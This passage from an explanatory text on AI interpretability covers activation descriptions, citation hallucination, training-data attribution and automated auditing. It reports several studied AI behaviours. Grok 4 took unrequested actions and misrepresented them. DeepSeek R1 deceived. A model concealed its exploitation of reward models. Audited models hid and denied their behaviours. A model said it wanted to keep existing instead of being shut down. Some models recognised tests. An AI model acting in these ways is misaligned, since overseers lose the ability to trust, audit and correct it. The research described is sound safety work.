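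Bazzani and Mossing also found that a better reconstruction does not always mean a more useful description. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps of training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less helpful for working out when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. They suggest that the verbaliser had replaced this information with details that were more useful to the reconstructor.

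Their results are also some evidence that text inversion is not a complete explanation. Qwen3-8B judged the native language of an essay's author, the age of a blog's author and the period of a book better from the NLA's descriptions than from the texts themselves. The activations apparently contained information that the model could not put into words when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the texts, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source, so an examiner with a stronger model might not need the NLA for such questions.

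Their test on misleading hints is the most relevant to the loan applicant. Qwen3-8B answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one in which the square marked a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, the NLA's description had to show whether the square had caused the mistake. The researchers could check this because they had also asked the question without the square. After the early stages, neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the NLA raised the score on this test.

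*Would this change your answer?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the model's activations. Bazzani and Mossing report that several such tools, including NLAs, did not improve on predictions made from the conversation alone. An activation records what the model computed for the application it received, but it may contain little about what the model would have done with a different one, which is what the applicant is asking.

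### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested a great many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so a few seemed to respond by chance.

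*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from research on neural networks. Sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in networks with random weights. In the paper's own demonstration, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to such a network. Some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. The network had learned nothing about films or language, but different sentences still produced different activations, and the classifier could use those differences.

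Correcting for the number of tests, as Arcuschin and colleagues did in their search for biases, removes the false positives that are easiest to catch. The classifier's success is harder to interpret, because its accuracy can be well above chance and still have nothing to do with what a trained network has learned.

The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. It recommends that researchers run the same analysis on a network with the same design but random weights, and count only what the trained network adds. For example, if a hypothetical classifier reached 85% accuracy on the trained network and 75% on the random one, only the 10-point difference would be evidence that training taught the network about sentiment, not the full 35 points above guessing. The paper also recommends reporting how much the explanation varies with the choice of data and settings.

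The paper also discusses whether the evidence supports only one explanation, a property statisticians call identifiability. Large networks often have several routes to the same result. A loan model might have one route that rejects an applicant because of her debt and another that does so because of her religion, either of which is enough alone. Switching off just one would leave the rejection in place, so a researcher who tested them one at a time could conclude that neither mattered. Combinations of interventions could reveal both routes, but a large network has too many combinations to try them all.

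An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the subject, so a random network is not a practical comparison because its verbaliser would be unable to write. Other comparisons can serve the same purpose. Anthropic's figures for real conversations show how often the descriptions mention testing when there is no test, and the references to Russian were meaningful because the descriptions mentioned almost no other languages. The examiner of the loan model could compare descriptions of applications with and without the sentence about religion. If religion came up in 30 of 100 descriptions with the sentence and 25 of 100 without it, she would learn very little. If the counts were 30 and 1, she could be fairly sure that the model's activations contained the information. She would still not know whether the model had used it, since a network can represent a fact that has no effect on its answer.

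## Finding out where a model learned a fact

Someone who knows that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw may remember reading it in a biography. A language model usually has no such memory. It may have processed the fact in dozens of differently worded articles, but training keeps no record of which text changed which weights. When a user asks the model where it learned the fact, it computes a likely reply, as it does when asked to explain a decision.

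The reply may well name a biography. How much that is worth depends on where the reference came from:

- A retrieved citation comes from a search. Software around the model looks up web pages and adds them to the model's input, and the model cites one of them. The user can open the page and check it, but the model may have learned the fact long before the search.
- A citation from memory is text that the model generates from its weights, one token at a time. The work may not exist. If it does exist, it may still have played no part in the model's training.
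- A trace to training data comes from a separate program, which searches the texts the model learned from or estimates their effect on the answer.

Only a trace addresses the question of where the model learned the fact, and it is by far the hardest of these to obtain.

### References that do not exist

A model trained to predict text learns the format of a reference (surnames, year and title) more easily than the details of any particular reference. Post-training can make this worse. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that human feedback may penalise a model for admitting it doesn't know and reward a confident, well-formed answer.

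*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many of the invented references combined real researchers' names with fictitious titles, so recognizing an author's name doesn't show that a reference is real.

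*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 later models and found that the share of invalid citations ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek to 94.93% for Hunyuan. Neither letting the models search online nor having them reason in writing first had a consistent effect. Several of these models already have successors, so the figures are better evidence of how much models vary than of how a current model will behave.

Some invented references end up in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 146,932 appeared during 2025 in three preprint collections and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. The researchers compared the number of references that matched no known work with the number they would normally expect, and assumed the trend up to August continued through December. Most affected papers had only a modest proportion of such references, which suggests that people accepted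 a model's list without checking every item.

A reference can also be partly right. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented works from real works cited with the wrong authors, year or other details. It cites an analysis of 100 faulty citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, which found that 66 of the citations were completely fabricated. Anyone can check whether a work exists and supports the claim, and this is worth doing, but it doesn't show where the model learned the fact. Even if a model cites a real biography of Curie that gives Warsaw as her birthplace, it may have learned the fact from another source.

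### Matching an answer with the training text

The most direct kind of trace is a text search. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system from the Allen Institute for AI that compares an answer with everything its model was trained on. The institute's OLMo models are unusual in that their training data is public. For the largest model in the study, the data consists of 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the material used in post-training. A trace has five steps:

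1. The program finds the passages of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, and extends each one as far as the match continues. A passage may not run on past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the passages that are least likely to occur by chance. To score a passage, it multiplies the frequencies of its tokens. Three tokens that make up 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of all tokens give a score of one in a billion. The program keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens in the answer.
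3. It retrieves up to 10 documents that contain each passage.
4. It merges passages that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards distinctive words shared with the user's question and the model's answer.

In a test on 98 conversations with answers of 458 tokens on average, the search took 4.46 seconds per answer. It is this fast because the institute prepares a list in advance of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To look up a phrase, the program finds where the phrase would belong in the list. The longest match from the start of the phrase must be one of the two entries on either side of that place, so the program doesn't have to read the rest.

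When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the system highlighted the sentence and listed web pages containing the same words. A user could open one and judge whether it was reliable. This is a quick way to check a fact, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or even as citations for it.

This caution is needed because the model may have learned the fact mainly from pages that phrase it differently, and then happened to use a common wording. A page that contains the matching words may also go on to deny the claim. Many of the listed documents are only loosely related to the answer. When GPT-4o rated them for relevance, the top-ranked document scored an average of 1.82 out of 3.

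The search can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It worked well on excerpts of 7 tokens, but fell far behind another method on excerpts longer than 15, because every new name interrupted the match. Rewording a sentence about Marie Curie would interrupt the match in the same way.

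### The effect of leaving a document out

A document helped cause an answer if the model would have answered differently without it. One could find out by training the model again with that document removed, but this would mean a complete training run for every document. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the result without retraining. They adapted a technique that statisticians had developed in the 1970s to find out how much a single observation affects a result. The estimate is:

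change in f without document z ≈ (1 ÷ n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f is whatever the examiner wants to explain, such as the probability that the model answers "Warsaw".
- n is the number of training documents.
- L(z) is the loss on document z, a measure of how badly the model predicts its text.
- ∇ stands for a gradient, a list with one number for each weight. ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z would change if each weight rose slightly, and ∇f describes how f would change.
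- H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how sharply the average loss over all documents curves as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is the equivalent of dividing by H. Where the curve is steep, the other documents hold the weights firmly in place, and removing one document moves them very little.

A toy model with a single weight, w, shows how the parts fit together. Its only task is to state the height of a tower in metres, and its answer is simply w. Of its 100 training documents, 99 give the height as 100 metres and one gives it as 200. The loss on a document is the squared error, (w − height)², so training settles on the average height, 101. To estimate the effect of removing the odd document, the examiner needs three numbers:

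- ∇f is 1, because the answer rises by exactly as much as w does.
- ∇L(z) is 2 × (101 − 200) = −198.
- H is 2, the curvature of a squared error.

change in the answer ≈ 1/100 × 1 × 1/2 × (−198) = −0.99

By this estimate, the model would answer 100.01 without the odd document. Retraining on the other 99 gives exactly 100, so the estimate is very close. The same calculation gives a change of +0.01 for removing any one of the documents with the right height.

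The one wrong document therefore has 99 times as much influence as any of the right ones. Koh and Liang note that examples the model predicts badly tend to have more influence, and that outliers can dominate. The toy model also shows a problem with asking for the source of a widely repeated fact. The 99 correct documents together keep the answer close to 100, but removing any one of them makes almost no difference. The same is probably true of Marie Curie's birthplace, which the model could have learned without any one of its many sources.

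### From handwritten digits to large language models

Koh and Liang checked their estimates on a simple model that recognised handwritten digits. They removed influential training images one at a time, retrained the model after each removal, and found that the real changes closely matched their estimates. The mathematics assumes that training has found the one best setting of the weights. That was true of the simple model, but developers of large networks usually stop training before the weights settle, and many settings may be equally good.

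The Hessian's size is also an obstacle, because it has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 64 billion billion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation manageable for models with up to 52 billion weights. Its method, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of the Hessian using two much smaller tables.

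In one test, researchers looked for the training texts that most influenced an AI assistant's statement that it did not consent to being shut down and wanted to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts merely shared words with the statement, such as "continue" and "existing", and one concerned the history of Anglican bishops. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. The larger model was apparently influenced by texts that had a similar theme but few of the same words, so a text search would not have found them.

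Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many texts, which is evidence against the idea that a model typically repeats a handful of passages. Surprisingly, a text had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" could help a model complete "The capital of Poland is", but "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" would contribute almost nothing.

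These findings depend on the estimates being right, and the researchers acknowledge that influence functions match real retraining poorly for neural networks. EK-FAC approximates something closer to a small adjustment of the finished model that gives a text more or less weight while keeping everything else nearly the same. It may miss large reorganisations that occur during training. Grosse and colleagues could also search only a fraction of the pre-training data, so more influential texts may exist.

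The methods now in use differ mostly in how they simplify the Hessian. Those that need the least compute ignore it and compare the two gradients directly. TrackStar, a method from Google DeepMind, compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead trains one copy of the model slightly towards the answer and another slightly away from it, then ranks training texts by how much their loss differs between the copies.

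### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

One would expect the documents that most influence the answer "Warsaw" to be those that say where Curie was born. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used TrackStar to test this for 5,415 facts. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of 365 million web texts, and searched the whole collection for influential documents. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes.

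For comparison, they used BM25 and Gecko, a model that finds texts with similar meanings. Neither uses information about the model whose answers it traces. The researchers measured how often the top 10 texts included one that stated the fact. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved text and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

| Method | Facts with a text that states them in the top 10 | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
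|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

An ordinary search was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact, but the texts TrackStar found had over twice as much effect on the answer. In a related experiment on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 points for the sentences TrackStar found.

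Some of the texts that TrackStar ranks highest suggest how the model arrives at its answers. The model correctly answered that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top text for that answer was about a professor in California whose first name is Alemayehu. The model may have produced an Ethiopian city because the name is Ethiopian. Other top texts make no sense as sources, such as one about a gaming podcast for the question of which city Cadillac was founded in.

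The extra training step measures what a text would add now, which may differ from what it contributed during the original training. If a model has already learned a fact well, training on another statement of it changes the model very little. Chang and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why texts stating very common facts rank low. The measured gap between the texts that state a fact and the texts that influence the answer may therefore be larger than the real one. The gap also narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, which the researchers take as a sign that more capable models rely more on texts that state the fact.

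When a model answers a question that requires reasoning, the document containing the answer may have little influence on its reply. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) gave two Cohere models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems each. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pre-training documents by their influence on each reply. The top 500 documents included the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematical problems, the researchers found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, although the sample contained answers to some of the steps.

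The influential documents for the mathematical problems mostly demonstrated a method. When the models had to calculate the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for calculating it in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence others with different numbers, but factual questions mostly showed no such overlap. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a procedure, which the researchers call procedural knowledge, and were not looking up stored answers.

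Their sample contained 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of what such models learn from, so it could have missed influential documents that contained the exact solutions. The researchers consider this unlikely for arithmetic as simple as (7 − 4) × 7, and the overlap between problems supports their view. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not show this overlap.

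The loan applicant who wants to know which texts shaped the model's treatment of religion is asking about something more like a procedure than a fact. The formula still applies, because f can be any behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the average difference in approval scores between applications with and without the sentence about religion. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines attribution for behaviours of this kind instead of single answers. The result will probably be a long list of texts, each with a small effect.

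### Checking the estimates against known sources

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence estimates performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, training that may not have converged and, more basically, the fact that a change in a model's weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which estimated influence was only weakly related to the actual effect of removing or reweighting training examples.

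Some checks have had better results. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to choose examples to remove from the data for a later stage of training, then retrained a 7-billion-parameter model without them. Its accuracy dropped significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples chosen at random or by comparing gradients directly. This shows that the chosen examples mattered as a group, but leaves open whether the ranking within the group was right and whether the same would hold for pre-training, where the check would take far too much computation.

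Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by teaching a model facts it cannot have learned elsewhere. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on documents about invented computer functions that always return the same value and about made-up rules for sorting objects. They then counted how many of the documents that taught a fact appeared at the top of each attribution method's ranking.

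TRAK and EK-FAC did much worse when many documents described the same function. TRAK, a widely used method, found the right document about 90% of the time when each function had only one, but when each had 50, its top 50 results included less than 10% of them. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, but mainly because the invented functions had distinctive names.

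Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the usual loss. Suppose p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The usual loss and an alternative based on the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), have gradients that point in the same direction but differ in length:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the alternative loss

If the model predicts a token with a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% as large as the alternative one. The few tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing to a document's score, and hundreds of irrelevant tokens outweigh them. Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test with 50 documents per function and as many distracting documents, this raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100% for the simplest gradient method.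 Across several methods and settings, the improvement was 35 to 72 percentage points.

Invented facts taught in a small, later stage of training are easier to trace than facts learned in pre-training on trillions of tokens, so the researchers also used an older benchmark of real facts. *TRAK* (2023) describes this benchmark, which consists of facts that a model gets right only after further training on a set of short texts. On this benchmark, the change of loss alone improved results by up to 4.9 times in tests that involved retraining the model.

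Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the corresponding check on pre-training in *Under the Influence*, using models small enough to train twice. They trained one model on all of English Wikipedia. For the other, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and for less common names they also deleted sentences that mentioned only one half. They tested 3,221 facts with multiple-choice questions.

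The first model knew 20.5% of these facts (about 660). The second failed on 261 of those, so it still chose the right answer for about 400 facts whose most obvious sources had been removed from its data. It may have guessed from related facts or from how common each answer was. Its data also still included sentences that mentioned only a very common name, such as France.

For the 261 facts that depended on the deleted sentences, a good method should have ranked those sentences at the top. But at best, 26% of the top 10 sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. With K-FAC, which is closely related to EK-FAC, 66% mentioned only one half, for example Paris but not France. The methods did better on some points of grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top 10 contained the right construction.

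Sentences that mention only Paris may have taught the model that "Paris" is a likely answer. But the scoring method favours very short texts, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", in which one name makes up most of the content. The study cannot fully separate these explanations, and it used only one training run per model. The best scores also came from comparing the influence on a right answer with the influence on a wrong one, so the examiner must already know the right answer.

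Because the methods disagree, the choice of method can decide the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim and ignore negative results from the others. People in a dispute over which authors deserve payment for a model's output would be tempted to do this. An examiner who reports a source should list every method she tried, including those that did not find it.

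### Teaching a model to name its sources

Developers could also train a model to store where a fact came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues gave every pre-training document a unique identifier. They pre-trained the model on the documents and their identifiers, then trained it further on questions about some of the documents, providing the answer and the right identifier for each question. They then asked it about documents that were not used in this second stage.

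This last step tests whether the model has done more than memorise the pairs of answers and identifiers from the second stage, since memorising those pairs wouldn't help it with the other documents. To succeed, it has to connect a fact with an identifier it saw only in pre-training, and cite documents that weren't used to teach it to cite. Training on only some of the documents also saves money, because writing questions for an entire pre-training collection would be very expensive.

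The model still recalls the identifier from memory and may produce the wrong one. An identifier is easier to check than an invented book title, because the developer can look up the document and see whether it states the fact. Even if it does, the model may not have learned the fact from that document. When 50 documents state the same fact, the model may name one that had little effect on its weights, or one it could have learned the fact without. To find out, someone would have to remove documents and retrain the model, as they would to check estimates from influence functions.

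The approach also requires the developer to plan for it before pre-training, so it can't recover the sources of an existing model. It is best suited to facts that a particular document states, rather than skills such as calculating a slope, which have no single right identifier.

### Who can search the training data

Every tracing method needs the training data, and influence functions also need the model's weights. Liu and colleagues could build their system because the Allen Institute publishes both for its OLMo models. They say the system would work for any model if its provider had the full data, but the data behind modern language models is often proprietary. The studies of commercial models described here came from people with inside access. Grosse and colleagues worked with Anthropic's models, and Ruis did her research while at Cohere.

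Someone outside the company that developed a model can ask it for a source, check whether the source exists, and search the public web for the same words. Even if she finds a page with the exact sentence, the model may have learned the fact from that page, from a copy of it, or from neither. She can't tell whether the developer trained the model on the page or filtered it out, and she can't rule out a private source, such as licensed books or examples written for post-training.

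Publishing the data would create new problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a search tool makes it easier to find copyrighted text, personal information and offensive material in a collection. A developer could instead run searches on request and return only the results, but the person asking would have to trust that the search was complete.

Even researchers with access to a model's training data face limits. Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues searched only samples of the data, and both groups studied only pre-training, although post-training has a large effect on how an assistant behaves. Access to the data is most useful when the examiner already has a specific suspicion. Anthropic's researchers found the mismatched training examples behind Claude's unexpected Russian replies because they had learned what to look for from descriptions of its activations. A lender that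 uses a commercial model has neither the data nor the activations. If the model treats applicants differently because of their religion, the lender can measure the effect, but only the developer can look for the texts that produced it.

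## Investigating a model with automated auditors and activity records

Suppose a lender uses an AI agent, a language model that can look up files and send emails. The agent tells an applicant that she was rejected because of her debt, but a clerk notices that her debt was low. The agent may have lied, misread the file or left out another reason, and what the lender should do depends on which it was. Asking the agent, reading its reasoning and rerunning the application each give part of the answer. An investigation combines these methods, using quick ones to suggest explanations and slower ones to test them.

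In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson practised this on models that had cheated, deceived someone or reported wrongdoing without being told to. They drew their first hypotheses from the model's chain of thought. Careful changes to the prompt or the model's environment were by far the most effective way to test these hypotheses. In a real case nobody knows the right answer, so they also looked for agreement between methods unlikely to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's researchers had worked in a similar way on Claude's unexpected Russian replies.

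A developer can also look for problems before anyone has complained, by having one model investigate another.

### One run of an auditing agent

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025, and Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A run involves three models: the target under investigation, an auditor that questions it and a judge that scores the result. With an invented loan case, it would go like this:

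1. A researcher writes a seed instruction in ordinary language, such as "Find out whether a loan assistant gives rejected applicants false reasons."
2. The auditor turns this into a scenario. It writes instructions that make the target a lender's assistant, invents an applicant and decides which tools the target can use, such as one that looks up credit records.
3. The auditor writes the applicant's messages. When the target looks up her credit record, the auditor makes up the result. The conversation continues for several turns, and the auditor can try more than one version of it.
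4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deceiving the user or helping with something harmful.
5. A person reads the transcripts that the judge found most worrying.

The last step is necessary because the judge makes mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a lie, and the judge flags 9 of them along with 2% of the other 990. It will flag about 29 transcripts in total, of which about 20 are false alarms. A person can easily read 29 transcripts, so the judge is still useful as long as someone checks its findings.

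The judge can detect a lie only if the transcript contains evidence of it. If the invented credit record lists a small debt and the target tells the applicant that her debt is too large, the judge can detect the contradiction. But if the applicant's religion changed the decision and the target cites her debt instead, debt will look like a sensible reason, because the judge has no matching application from someone of another religion to compare with hers.

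Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) ran 181 seed instructions on each target twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, then scored each target's 362 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Because Opus 4.5 was both a target and a judge, it scored its own transcripts as well as its competitors', which is a good reason to use judges from several companies.

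Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models did. It would take actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresent them when the auditor questioned it. The transcript recorded these actions, so the model's account could be checked against them.

The scores run from 0 to 1 and are mainly useful for comparing models. A score of 0.1 for deception doesn't mean that a model deceives one user in ten. Anthropic points out that a score's absolute size depends on how many of the seed instructions could provoke the behaviour, a largely arbitrary number.

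Bloom, another open-source tool, measures how often and how severely a single behaviour occurs. The researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios to test for it. A lender could use Petri to discover that its assistant sometimes invents reasons, and Bloom to find out how common this is in the scenarios it generates. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four behaviours on 16 models.

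Gupta and colleagues also compared Bloom's results with labels they had assigned by hand, and found a strong correlation. Bloom reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. This is good evidence that its scores put cases in roughly the right order. But a judge that was always too severe could achieve the same correlation, so the scores need checking before anyone reads them as rates. The Petri 2.0 release doesn't report how often its judges agreed with people. Averaging three judges' scores reduces the effect of one judge's peculiarities, but not of a mistake that all three make.

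In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that version 3.0 came out at the same time and separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently.

### Making the scenario believable

When an auditor invents a whole company, implausible details can easily reveal the test, and a target that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Petri 2.0 therefore includes a realism classifier, a model that checks what the auditor is about to send. If the classifier flags something as implausible, the auditor has to rewrite it before the target sees it. Anthropic's researchers also added specific names, places and background to the seed instructions so that the auditor had less to make up.

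Some suspicious elements can't be removed from a test. For example, a test of whether a model will misuse private information must give it private information, even if that access seems suspicious. The researchers tried to remove only the avoidable clues, such as users who behave strangely or tools that give inconsistent results.

The new instructions alone reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned being in a test by 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are median reductions relative to the earlier rate. Anthropic expects that models will also recognize tests less often without saying so, but has no concrete evidence of how much less.

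The changes also made several models appear less likely to take drastic action on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, which came later and among ordinary material in the more realistic scenarios. A better score after a change to the test may therefore mean that the test has become worse at provoking the behaviour.

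In a later study of coding audits, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A judge model then compared each audit transcript with one from real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and chose the more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose the audit about half the time. It chose the audit in 4.6% of comparisons when the auditor lacked the real material and 32.8% when the auditor had it. In the most dramatic or implausible scenarios, the task itself made the transcript unconvincing, which limited how much real code could help. A lender has an advantage in making audits realistic because it can supply its own forms, files and past conversations.

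### Replaying a scene with one element changed

An audit can show what an agent did without showing why. To find out why, an investigator can rerun the scene with one element changed, as in the experiments that changed a name or religion. The scenes here are longer than in those experiments, and the investigator can change a document the agent opens, a tool it uses or the person it writes to.

In one of Aditya and Gerson's scenarios, a model had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review revealing that the main client used the company's product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights, often added a warning to the email. Its reasoning contained several explanations for the warning, including ethics, the law, the investors' interests and the company's reputation.

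Aditya and Gerson removed the material behind each possible motive, separately and together, and also changed who would receive the email. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether Kimi had disclosed the problem.

| Version of the scene | Runs in which Kimi K2.5 disclosed the problem |
|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
| Ethically troubling content removed | 35% |
| Material behind several motives removed together | about 3% |
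| Surveillance replaced with routine content | 0% |
| Email addressed to the company's board | 88% |
| Email addressed to a reporter | 29% |
| Email addressed to a regulator | 23% |
| Email addressed to landlords | 11% |

The ethical content had about three times as much effect as any other single motive, and removing the material about the company's reputation made almost no difference. However, ethics was not the reason Kimi cited most often. Kimi tended to endorse many reasons at once, so its own account was little help in ranking them.

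How often Kimi sent a warning also seemed to depend on how much money the recipient stood to lose. If it had been acting on ethics alone, one would expect it to warn a regulator at least as often as an investor, but it warned the regulator less often. An investigator who had tested only the ethical content would have found the largest cause of the warnings but missed the apparent role of the recipient's financial stake.

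Some causes had a visible effect only after others were removed. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect in the original scene, but it lowered the rate once the researchers had removed several other motives. Until then, any one of those motives had apparently been enough to keep the rate up. A loan model that can reject an applicant for either of two reasons poses the same difficulty, because removing one reason leaves the other in place.

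It can also be hard to know what an edit has changed. Removing the ethical content may also make the legal risk seem smaller, and sending a funding email to a landlord is odd. In fewer than 10% of runs, Kimi noticed that the scene looked like a test. It behaved much the same in those runs, and the researchers left them out of their analysis.

In another scenario, they traced a deception by DeepSeek R1 to a tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier behaviour, which they had written for it. None of the other models they studied did this. Few people would have guessed that cause from the deception alone. Aditya and Gerson conclude that replays can sometimes find a simple decisive cause, but that complicated cases are much harder.

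A replay also requires the same model and a copy of the environment it acted in. An investigator can easily restore a short conversation, but if the agent has sent emails, changed files and received replies from other agents, she may be able to reconstruct only part of that environment.

### Testing the auditors

An auditor that reports no problems may have missed some, so researchers test auditors on models with known flaws. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it.

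In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which four teams at Anthropic tried to find a model's hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this. Anthropic later used the same kind of motive to test its natural language autoencoders. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the training data, examined activations with sparse autoencoders and tried prompts designed to make the model misbehave. The fourth team could only prompt the model through an API, and it failed to find the objective.

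The game suggests that access matters a great deal, but it can't show which kind, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data. With only four teams, the fourth team's failure may also have come from differences in skill or luck. Still, an outside investigator of a commercial model is in much the same position as the team that failed.

A game with human teams is slow to repeat, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a reusable test with 56 models and an auditing agent that can use different sets of tools. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked directly.

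The most effective tools had other language models write varied prompts for the target. This is encouraging for outsiders, because sending prompts doesn't require access to a model's weights. The finding doesn't contradict the auditing game's result, since the hidden behaviours were different and an agent with helpers can try far more prompts than a few people can.

Success also depended on how the researchers had created the flaw. Models trained on invented documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, which are examples of the behaviour itself. One possible reason is that the documents put the behaviour into words that the model can repeat. Models trained more thoroughly not to confess were also harder to audit.

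If two artificial ways of creating the same flaw lead to such different results, an accidental flaw may well produce different results again. Researchers usually create a model organism by training it briefly on one subject, which can leave a distinct trace. An accidental flaw may come from many small influences spread throughout training, like the texts that shape a model's treatment of religion. It may appear only in rare situations, or take a form that nobody has thought to include in a benchmark.

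Auditing games also differ from real audits because the auditor can safely assume the model has a flaw and keep looking until it finds a plausible candidate. An auditor that did this with a sound model would report a flaw that doesn't exist. A success rate on flawed models doesn't measure how often that would happen, which a company that audits every new model needs to know.

Accidental flaws could also be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to deny them and it may show them openly. The Russian replies were an accidental flaw that users could see without any audit. Model organisms are still the best way to compare auditing tools, because only their flaws are known in advance, but success rates on them don't measure the chance of catching a real problem. When METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, assessed how companies' agents might behave, it relied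 on real incidents, the incentives created by training and experiments with model organisms, among other evidence. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), it gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to artificial demonstrations.

### Searching the records of an incident

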